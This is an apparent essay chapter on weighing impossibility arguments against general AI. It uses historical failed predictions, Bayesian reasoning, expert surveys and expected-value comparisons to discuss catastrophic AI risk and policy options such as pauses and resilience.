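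Retractions give a rough indication of how often scientific arguments fail. Journals in a large medical database retracted about six papers in 100,000, but researchers using a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. These figures don't measure errors in impossibility proofs, but they make a failure rate of one in a million hard to believe.

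An argument can be wrong even if its arithmetic is right. Its model may leave something out, as happened with the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. The background theory can also be incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity produces heat inside it.

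### The collider case

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision could create a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that would turn the whole planet into more of itself.

The main argument that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider would not cause a strange-matter disaster was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and the Moon and stars are still there. One analysis used this to put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

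In 2005, five years after the collider started running, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. People could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this using data on when planets formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

The new limit was about 2,000 times lower than the old one. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula includes P(X | unsound) as well as the chance of a flaw.

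Two physicists gave three arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, would not destroy the Earth. The black holes should evaporate almost immediately. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have trapped similar ones created by cosmic rays, and it has survived. If that is wrong too, black holes capable of quickly consuming the Earth would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. The Earth would be in danger only if all three arguments failed.

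One of the two physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. If the safety case had a one in a billion chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant a one in a billion chance of disaster, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times 10⁻⁴⁰.

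Ord and colleagues asked how small the risk of disaster would have to be for the collider to be acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a probability of about 1.5 in ten million for a disaster that kills everyone. If one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without an argument for it. They may have been too cautious, since nothing in known physics made a disaster likely even without the safety case, and the one flaw that was found did not reveal a larger danger.

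If an argument that AI can't reach general intelligence turned out to be wrong, the chance of someone building it would be much higher than a collider's chance of destroying a planet by accident. Thousands of well-funded people are trying to build general intelligence, while nobody was trying to make a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Human brains also show that matter can have general intelligence.

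### A proof of impossibility, in numbers

Suppose someone publishes a proof that neural networks can never reach general intelligence, and a careful reader is 95% confident that it is sound. The reader also thinks that if the proof is wrong, there is a 20% chance that AI will become capable of causing a catastrophe. These numbers are illustrative. If a sound proof would remove the danger completely, the remaining probability of such AI is 5% × 20% = 1%.

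But trusting the proof means holding three beliefs. The reader might be 99% sure that the theorem is valid. If it is, they might be 80% sure that its definition of general intelligence matches the abilities people are worried about. If both are true, they might be 70% sure that there is no other route to the same danger, such as a different kind of program or a network that helps a human attacker. The chance that all three hold is 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 55%. Multiplying the remaining 45% by 20% gives about 9%.

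| Trust in the whole argument | If 5% chance of dangerous capability when it fails | If 20% | If 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 1% | 2.5% |
| About 55% | 2.2% | 8.9% | 22% |

Mathematicians can do most about the first of the three beliefs, but it affects the result least. If a computer checked every line of the proof and raised confidence in it from 99% to 100%, the result would fall only from 8.9% to 8.8%. The 99% is also fairly realistic, since OpenAI had to withdraw three of the proofs it published on 372 open problems in October, or slightly under 1%.

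Existing arguments have had trouble with the other two beliefs. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof switched from human behaviour to arbitrary data. The theorems in *Perceptrons* were valid, but adding layers got around them. A sceptic can make "no other route" more believable by choosing an argument that covers every computer program, as Landgrebe and Smith do, but their broader argument is less reliable because they have no theorem.

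A second argument would help if it were independent of the first. If each had a 45% chance of failing and either would be enough on its own, both would fail about 20% of the time, and the remaining probability would be about 4%. But arguments against machine intelligence often share an assumption, such as that past experience can't prepare a machine for new situations. If that assumption is false, every argument that relies on it fails.

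### Moonshine

Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy is probably the most famous failed impossibility claim in physics. In 1932 his Cambridge colleagues John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but by Rutherford's later estimate only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. At a million electronvolts per proton, the experimenters would have put in about six million times as much energy as they got out.

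In September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who thought we could use atomic energy was "talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes the whole sentence, which includes the condition "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a short report in the Ashburton Guardian, a New Zealand newspaper, dropped that condition two days after he spoke and said experiments had shown that the hope of releasing this energy was moonshine.

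The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* on 12 September and thought of a way around the problem that day, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If a nucleus hit by one neutron released two, those could hit two more nuclei, then four, and so on, with no need to accelerate anything. The first such chain reaction ran on 2 December 1942.

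Szilard's prediction was less convincing at the time than it seems in hindsight. He didn't know of any element that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. His 1934 patent proposed beryllium, which doesn't work, and relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed. A sensible physicist could have read it in 1935 and put it aside. Uranium turned out to work, but that became clear only after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in December 1938 that neutrons could split it.

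Many of the best physicists shared Rutherford's doubts. A newspaper reported in 1934 that Albert Einstein thought the effort to release nuclear energy fruitless. In January 1936 Niels Bohr said that the more people learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". Others disagreed. Lev Landau remarked in 1934 that a reaction in which neutrons released further neutrons would be enough, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive chain reactions in his 1935 Nobel lecture.

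Rutherford was less dogmatic than his reputation suggests. Around 1930 he privately suggested to a senior defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to Britain's defence. In 1936 he said publicly that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could produce slow ones in large numbers with little energy.

His calculation about protons was also correct, and nobody generates power by firing accelerated protons at lithium. But the limit he found applied only to that method, and nuclear power came from a different one.

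### Flight and perpetual motion

The astronomer Simon Newcomb made a similar argument about flying machines shortly before the Wright brothers flew in December 1903. Doubling a machine's dimensions gives its wings four times the area but makes it eight times as heavy, so a machine big enough to carry a person seemed bound to be too heavy. But lift also grows with the square of the speed, so the larger machine can support its weight by flying about 1.4 times as fast. It also doesn't have to be a scaled-up copy of the smaller one.

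Like Rutherford, Newcomb limited his claim to known materials and known forces, and he allowed that later discoveries might change his conclusion. This caveat excuses him less than it excuses Rutherford. Atomic energy needed a discovery that nobody had made in 1933, whereas the Wrights flew with wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, which were already available to Newcomb.

Claims that perpetual motion is impossible have held up much better. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for machines that run forever without fuel. The Academy was right, even though physicists didn't work out the law of conservation of energy until the 1840s. Inventors have kept trying since then, and none has succeeded.

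The discovery of radioactivity severely tested that law. Radium glowed and stayed warm with no visible source of energy, and in 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether it would provide lamps that burned forever without oil. But the energy turned out to come from inside the atoms, which slowly decay. Research eventually proved the doubters wrong about atomic energy, but it did not show that perpetual motion was possible.

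The successful claim, that perpetual motion is impossible, covers every machine, whatever its design, and follows from a law that physicists have tested in every part of their subject. Rutherford and Newcomb had considered only particular methods. A second difference, which is easier to check in advance, is whether nature already provides an example. Birds showed that flight was possible, and radium and the Sun showed that atoms could release energy, but nothing in nature runs forever without a source of energy.

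General intelligence in a machine seems possible, like flight, rather than impossible, like perpetual motion, because people are intelligent and are made of ordinary matter. A claim that transformers can't reach it is more like Rutherford's claim about protons. Even if it is entirely right about transformers, people may build general intelligence another way.

Mathematics offers an even clearer example of a real limit that is easy to get around. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no one can divide every angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. The theorem will never be overturned, but anyone who makes two marks on the ruler can do it, by a method usually credited to Archimedes.

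### Which claims people remember

Lists of failed predictions make impossibility claims look less reliable than they are. People repeat Rutherford's remark because it turned out to be wrong, but they have no reason to repeat an engineer's correct prediction that a bridge would collapse or an engine would never run. A list of famous failures can show that experts are sometimes wrong, but not how often.

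Badash and colleagues' history of a whole debate is more informative. They collected four decades of opinion on atomic energy, and the optimists predicted badly too. In the early 1900s newspapers calculated that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world, but nothing of the kind happened for decades afterwards. In 1933 a Berlin physicist was hopeful about using lightning to accelerate particles. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane thought people would eventually release useful amounts of atomic energy, but only after they had travelled to the Moon.

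Even this history is a biased sample, since historians are interested in atomic energy because it worked. A fair count would start with every impossibility claim experts made in some year, chosen before anyone knew the outcome, and follow each one for a century. Without such a count, the record is a reason to check what an argument covers and whether nature contains a counterexample, but it can't be used to estimate a percentage for the formula.

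### How much should a success change?

Evidence about real systems can also change how confident anyone should be that a limit exists. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that neural networks have a certain limit. She thinks a network would have a 10% chance of passing a certain test if the limit existed, and a 60% chance if it didn't. A network then passes. Out of 100 equally likely cases, the network passes in 5 of the 50 where the limit exists and in 30 of the 50 where it doesn't. The limit exists in 5 of those 35 cases, so her confidence in it should fall to about 14%.

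If the network had failed instead, her belief should have risen to about 69% (45 cases out of 65). A failure would change her belief less than a success because networks often fail for ordinary reasons, such as poor instructions or too little training.

Repeating the calculation for every new success would eventually make her more certain than any evidence about such a poorly understood subject could justify. A second success would lower her belief to 2.7% and a third to 0.5%. If she treated OpenAI's results on 372 problems as 372 separate pieces of evidence, the odds against the limit would be a number with 290 digits.

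She would be wrong to treat the results as independent. The same model produced all of them after the same training, and all of them are proofs, which others can check. Once it had solved the first few problems, further solutions were likely whether or not networks have a limit elsewhere. Suppose that, after one success, a second has a probability of 80% if the limit exists and 90% if it doesn't. The second success then lowers her belief in the limit only from 14% to 13%. Even hundreds more successes of the same kind would give her almost no evidence about a different ability.

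The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind largely because of progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) points out that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that in autumn 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. He accepts that the progress has favoured work that is easy to verify, and quotes Ord's remark that there is "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields.

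Patel replies that AI research doesn't need much of that. A company mostly wants to know whether a new method makes its models better, which it can find out by trying it. He therefore expects machines to be good at AI research for the same reason they are good at proofs, and he expects automated research to overcome their other weaknesses. The first expectation is plausible, but the second depends on whether those weaknesses can be solved at all, and more success in mathematics can't settle that. Success in a job that takes years and has no checker would be stronger evidence, because someone who believed in a limit would have more reason to expect failure there.

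The calculation also works only if people choose their probabilities before they see the result. Otherwise a sceptic can decide afterwards that the success was to be expected.

### What do experts expect?

In March 2025 the AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, published a survey that sceptics still cite (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other systems with bodies, so the 76% may be a share of a much smaller group than 475.

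The question was about current approaches, so people could have answered "very unlikely" whether they expected a new method to succeed within five years or thought machines would never achieve general intelligence. Other answers suggest that many respondents had a new combination of methods in mind. Of those who answered, 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, the older approach based on explicit rules and logic. The panel that wrote the report saw "no intrinsic obstacles" to embodied machines with human-level performance or better. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report listed weak long-term planning, the inability to keep learning and the lack of a structured memory of events among the shortcomings of current systems. These shortcomings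 are good reasons to want better methods, but they don't prove that better methods can't exist.

The survey also came before the mathematical results of 2026 and before models learned to play the ARC-AGI-3 games, so some of the researchers would probably answer differently now. AAAI doesn't seem to have repeated the question.

The Forecasting Research Institute did ask whether general intelligence will arrive at all in a newer survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it collected answers from a panel of AI experts and from superforecasters, who have a strong record in forecasting contests. To count as general intelligence, a commercially available system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times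 the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most members of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's estimate of when was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

News reports tend to keep the year and drop the assumption. A date that assumes arrival this century says nothing about the chance that it never arrives. Someone who thought general intelligence was 99% likely to be impossible could still name 2050 as the most reasonable date for the other 1%. To get an overall forecast, we have to combine the two answers: 80% of 50% is about a 40% chance by 2050, and 80% of 25% is about a 20% chance by 2039. (Medians from a group don't multiply exactly, so these are approximations.)

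The median expert's remaining 20% covers several outcomes besides "never": arrival after 2100, systems that are too expensive, a ban on selling them, and a panel that can't agree on whether a system qualifies. The probability that the median expert gives to a fundamental limit is therefore only part of that 20%.

Experts' forecasts of AI have their own weaknesses. The same survey asked how long a software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, models would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR estimated the figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours. A forecast for 2050 might be wrong by much more, in either direction.

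By November some well-informed people expected superintelligence much sooner. Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put it at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects machines that match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. His view changed this much in about three months, so it could change back.

Two weeks later he hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*. They disagreed about how likely a feedback loop is in which AI systems improve AI research and so produce better systems, without needing more computing power. Erdil put the chance at 10 to 20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) summarises Erdil's estimate as about a 20% chance of machines better than any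 human expert before 2029.

Erdil is the sceptic in that discussion, but his doubts are about speed. He thinks there isn't enough evidence that research would accelerate so much with a fixed supply of computing power and data. His median date for the full automation of work is 2040. Unlike the survey's 2050, that date doesn't seem to assume that automation will happen, so he presumably thinks there is at least a 50% chance that machines will be doing all of people's work by then.

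## How much should a small remaining probability count?

A one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe justifies a lot of spending on safety, but not every precaution that someone might propose. Whether a precaution is worth taking depends at least as much on what it involves as on the probability of catastrophe. Almost no argument is needed for a cheap measure that helps whether or not neural networks have a fundamental limit, but a long halt to AI development would need a strong case.

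### Eight million expected deaths

Suppose that someone has allowed for possible mistakes in the impossibility arguments and still sees a 1% chance that AI will become capable of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that such AI would have a 10% chance of causing one within 50 years, and that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. These numbers, like those in the calculations below, are invented to show the reasoning. The chance of catastrophe is 1% × 10%, or one in 1,000, so the expected number of deaths is 8 billion divided by 1,000, or 8 million.

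An expected value is the average of all possible results, each weighted by its probability. Eight million is not a forecast, because in 999 cases out of 1,000 nobody dies and in the other case everybody does. The figure is useful for comparing this danger with others, and it changes in proportion to each of the numbers behind it:

| Chance of dangerous capability | Chance that it causes a catastrophe | Deaths in the catastrophe | Expected deaths |
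|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10% | 8 billion | 72 million |
| 1% | 10% | 8 billion | 8 million |
| 0.1% | 10% | 8 billion | 800,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 800 million | 800,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 8 billion | 8,000 |

Whether a precaution is worthwhile also depends on how much of the risk it would remove. If it removed a hundredth of a one-in-1,000 risk, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation. A government willing to spend $1 million per life saved (American agencies usually go above $10 million) should pay up to $80 billion for it. If the risk were one in a million, the same precaution would save 80 lives and be worth $80 million. A precaution that has no effect is worth nothing however large the risk, and one that backfires does more harm when the risk is larger.

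The average can hide a lot of disagreement. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry for the same prize as *My argument against AGI*, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% but warned that "means are misleading" when the inputs are this uncertain. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk is one in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in 100. The average is about one in 1,000, although the true risk is most likely a hundred times smaller. Someone who has to decide immediately can still use the average, because expected deaths depend only on that, but the spread matters to someone who could find out more before deciding.

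### Risks that regulators already act on

Engineers routinely take precautions against events much less likely than one in 1,000. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (1997), has an objective that a reactor's core should suffer serious damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, puts the corresponding objective for a large early release of radioactive material at one in 100,000 per year.

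The AI figure covers 50 years, so it comes to about one in 50,000 per year, a fifth of the core damage objective. That doesn't show that a strict regulator would accept the AI risk, because core damage need not kill anyone. In 1979 about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the radiation killed nobody at the time.

The regulator's broader safety goals allow a fairer comparison. One is that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's ordinary risk of dying in an accident, a limit of about one in two million per year. The AI risk is 40 times higher, and it applies to everyone on Earth, not only people who live near a power plant. EPRI also reports that real plants have a large margin, so even a plant that barely met the engineering objectives would put its neighbours at much less risk than the safety goals allow.

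For large passenger aircraft, American and European guidance sets a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour for each type of failure that would destroy the aircraft. Spread over the roughly 438,000 hours in fifty years, the AI risk is about 2.3 in a billion per hour. The rates are similar, but a flight hour endangers a few hundred people who chose to board. An aircraft can also have around a hundred types of failure that would destroy it, so its total risk per hour may be higher than the AI figure.

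These comparisons show that one in 1,000 isn't too small to act on, but not that the AI figure is as trustworthy as the others. Engineers can test pumps and valves, and they can check their estimates against the record of commercial reactors. Those reactors have had five major meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American objective. There is no comparable record for checking estimates of AI catastrophe.

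Even so, the NRC doesn't treat its numbers as exact. Its staff have generally compared risk estimates with the safety goals without stating how confident they are in the estimates. The NRC also instructed them to use the goals as a general guide to writing regulations, not to decide individual licences. A rough estimate of AI risk could similarly help a government decide how seriously to take the problem without settling whether to ban a particular model.

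### A stranger with magical powers

If a small chance of an enormous loss can justify a lot of spending, a large enough loss may seem to justify anything. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this worry "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a short dialogue of the same name. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep any promise he makes is one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). So the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 100 days, and the money in the wallet is worth only one. Pascal always maximises expected value, so he hands it over.

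The obvious solution is to ignore very small probabilities. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that we should treat them as zero, however much is at stake, because people who always maximise expected value will sometimes take gambles that will almost certainly ruin them for nothing. Nicholas Smith had defended a similar view in 2014. The idea goes back at least to 1714, when the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a letter.

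Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the simple version of this rule doesn't work, because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. An AI catastrophe with a probability of one in 1,000 could happen in billions of slightly different ways, each of which might be unlikely enough to ignore. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which ignores only the most extreme results at each end of the range, except to break ties. With a threshold of one in 10,000, an outcome as bad as human extinction would count whenever its total probability was higher than that, however many ways it could happen.

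But any rule of this kind has a drawback, as their main example shows. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives her 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Every trade looks good, since it multiplies the prize by ten and barely changes the odds. After 50,000 trades, her chance of surviving the night is less than one in 10²¹.

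Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has one of three unattractive features. If the theory is reckless, she should give up something certain for an arbitrarily small chance of something vast. If it is timid, she may at some point refuse a trade however much the devil adds to the prize. Otherwise, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. The same problem arises for losses, with years of suffering in place of years of happiness.

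Some philosophers accept recklessness, which Wilkinson calls fanaticism. His paper *In defence of fanaticism* argues that the alternatives are worse. For example, a person who rejects fanaticism may have to choose between two charities partly on the basis of what happened in ancient Egypt, although neither charity can change it. One way this can happen is if value has an upper limit, because the good a charity can add then depends on how much good there has already been. His argument does not assume that people should maximise expected value, as an online *Summary* of the paper notes.

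Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that such arguments are not persuasive as they stand, because the general principles behind them also conflict with fanaticism. Narrower versions of the principles do support fanaticism, so Russell finds every consistent position strange. Nobody has a solution that most philosophers accept.

The decision about AI doesn't have to wait for a solution to these paradoxes. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in 1,000, it is ten trillion times the chance that Pascal gave the mugger's magic. The devil would need about 6,900 trades to reduce the dying woman's odds to one in 1,000, and by then the prize would be a number of years with more than 6,900 digits. The paradoxes depend on prizes this large, but the AI calculation counts only the 8 billion people alive, so if the probability of catastrophe is below one in 8 billion, the expected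 number of deaths is less than one.

The calculation becomes more like Pascal's mugging if we include everyone who might live in the future. If 10³⁰ people could one day exist, even a one in 10¹⁸ chance of extinction would mean a trillion expected lives lost, and preventing it would outweigh nearly everything else. If that seems absurd, we can count only people alive today, which still leaves 8 million expected deaths.

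Proposed thresholds for ignoring small probabilities vary enormously. In the 18th century the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly a healthy 56-year-old's chance of dying within a day. Monton's threshold is about one in two quadrillion. A total AI risk of one in 1,000 is above both. But the annual risk is only one in 50,000, so if we applied Buffon's threshold to each year separately, we would ignore the risk every year and never consider the total. That seems a good reason to apply any threshold to the total risk.

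The probability that one person makes the difference is much smaller. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), Balfour imagines a mugger in a pub who asks for a pint and argues from the minute chance that an everyday action affects humanity's future. Someone who works on AI safety might also doubt that their contribution matters. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such work to voting. A single vote has a tiny chance of deciding an election, but few people consider voting a Pascal's mugging. If a million people each lower the risk by one in 10 billion, together they lower it by one in 10,000, which saves 800,000 lives in expectation. A government choosing a policy for all of them should use the total.

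### Can anyone trust the number?

A more serious objection is that nobody knows whether the probability is one in ten, one in 1,000 or one in a million. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a government should be able to justify its estimates to the people whose freedom it restricts. Insurers can estimate risks from records of past accidents, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. Astronomers can use physics and data on thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no comparable theory exists. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

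In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more, and a quarter of the forecasters put it close to zero.

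A forecaster's good record on other questions is little evidence that their estimates of very small probabilities are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a probability of one in a million. It would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better using one common scoring method, and about a trillion using another. So a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone noticing.

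This objection also applies to the one-in-1,000 figure. Both of the probabilities multiplied to get it are guesses, so the result is a guess as well. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong.

However, the objection also applies to a figure of zero, since nobody knows how often impossibility arguments turn out to be right. A sceptic who tells a government to ignore the danger is also offering an estimate, and an extreme one. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's prediction that restrictions on AI would make it worse.

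Hickman (2024), who works for the forecast-collecting website Metaculus, similarly notes in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who avoid numbers still make predictions with words such as "negligible", which mean different things to different readers. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist when she gave a 15% chance of AI catastrophe, and without the number her audience would have badly misunderstood her.

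Hickman's best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The forecasters clearly did better, but they had fresh news every day and found out the answer within weeks. Their success doesn't show that anyone can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a 0.01% risk. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for questions like the one about Ukraine, including questions about what AI will be able to do.

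Another option is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) includes imprecise probabilities among the main challenges to the standard theory of choice. If we can say only that the risk is between one in a million and one in 100, we can still look for measures that are worthwhile throughout that range. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this approach, favoring policies that suit a range of estimates and would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. The same reader sensibly added that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

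### What precautions cost

Narayanan and Kapoor insist that people who want to restrict AI must prove their case, because restrictions do harm. Most obviously, they delay useful technology. About 1.2 million people die on the roads each year. If self-driving cars would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 120,000 more deaths. Delaying new medicines could matter even more, since roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes.

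It is less clear how much a pause would delay these benefits. A halt to training larger language models need not affect self-driving cars. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, discovering drugs faster doesn't remove the need for clinical trials that take years. If they are right, a short pause might delay few cures, because hospitals and regulators would still be catching up with the models they already had. A pause of several decades would delay more.

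Restrictions also give power to whoever enforces them. A ban on large training runs needs someone to inspect data centres, and a licensing system lets officials decide which companies may build the strongest models. If only two or three companies qualify, they gain a large advantage over everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor mention limits on open models, which anyone can download and run. People who lose access to these models suffer a definite loss in return for protection against an uncertain danger. On the other hand, a few companies might dominate AI even without restrictions, because they can afford the most computing power.

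Finally, talk of extinction may distract from harm that AI is already causing, as *Red teaming existential risk from AI* and Marcus both argue. Officials do have limited time. But Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea on the public in 2025, in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about bias or misinformation.

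### Measures that help either way

Some precautions are worthwhile even if neural networks have a limit low enough to remove the danger of catastrophe. Others help only if there is no such limit:

| Measure | If a limit removes the danger | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before and after release | Finds mistakes and security flaws | Gives warning of dangerous abilities |
| Reporting incidents | Lets companies learn from one another's failures | Reveals dangerous behaviour while the damage is still small |
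| Backups and manual controls for essential services | Limit the harm from outages, storms and ordinary hackers | Limit what a hostile machine, or a person using one, can do |
| A long pause | Delays useful tools and prevents only lesser harms | Buys time to make powerful systems safe |
| A permanent ban | Gives those tools up for good | Prevents the catastrophe if everyone obeys |

Suppose the money needed to buy backup systems for hospitals and power stations could save 20,000 lives if spent another way, but the backups would prevent 30,000 deaths from ordinary failures. They would be worth buying even if the chance of an AI catastrophe were zero, and any protection they gave against one would be an added benefit.

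Now suppose a long pause delays benefits equivalent to saving 2 million lives. If dangerous AI is possible, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, which saves an expected 400 million lives (5% of 8 billion). The pause is therefore worthwhile if the chance that dangerous AI is possible is above 0.5% (2 million divided by 400 million). If that chance is 1%, the pause saves a net 2 million lives, but if it is 0.1%, the pause loses a net 1.6 million.

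So the answer changes within a range that nobody can narrow down with much confidence. It depends just as much on how well the pause works. If some countries carried on in secret and the pause lowered the chance of catastrophe only from 10% to 9%, it would be justified only if the chance of dangerous AI were above 2.5%. The unreliability of the numbers is therefore a much better argument against a long pause than against backups, though it doesn't show that a pause would be wrong.

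In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put resilience, the ability to withstand damage and recover from it, at the centre of AI policy. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and see making models safe as only one part of a broad portfolio. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, so their argument doesn't depend on AI having reached a limit. They think powerful models will be widely available, in which case defences that rely on keeping them out of the wrong hands will eventually fail.

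In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call such restrictions brittle because they depend on a single barrier, whereas resilience spreads the defence across society. They say governments have been slow to adopt resilience because it requires thousands of ordinary improvements by slow-moving agencies, and because action against a few AI companies is easier to justify. They warn that governments that don't invest in resilience now may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later.

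Others have begun to work out the details. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky's *Load-Bearing* (2026) sets out a resilience programme for American infrastructure and finds that AI use is growing faster than the ability to protect against its risks. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) argues that countries competing over AI should make resilience a core part of their strategy. Woollaston's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to AI resilience. At $1 million per life, that spending would be justified if it removed only 0.3% of a one in 1,000 risk. If the risk were one in a million, most of the benefit needed to justify it would have to come from preventing ordinary harm.

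Resilience works best against damage that leaves most of society able to recover, such as a blackout, a wave of fraud or even a pandemic. Its supporters tend to overlook that it would help much less against a system that was better than people at nearly everything and could anticipate their defences. Kapoor and his colleagues doubt that such a system would overcome every obstacle. If they are wrong, resilience might only slow it down, and a pause before anyone built it would have helped far more.

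### What is it worth to find out?

A government that could find out whether dangerous AI is possible would pause only if it were. With the numbers used above and a 1% chance that dangerous AI is possible, pausing without knowing gains 2 million lives on average. Finding out first would raise the average gain by about 2 million lives, to about 4 million, because the government would avoid the losses from a needless pause in the 99% of cases where dangerous AI is impossible.

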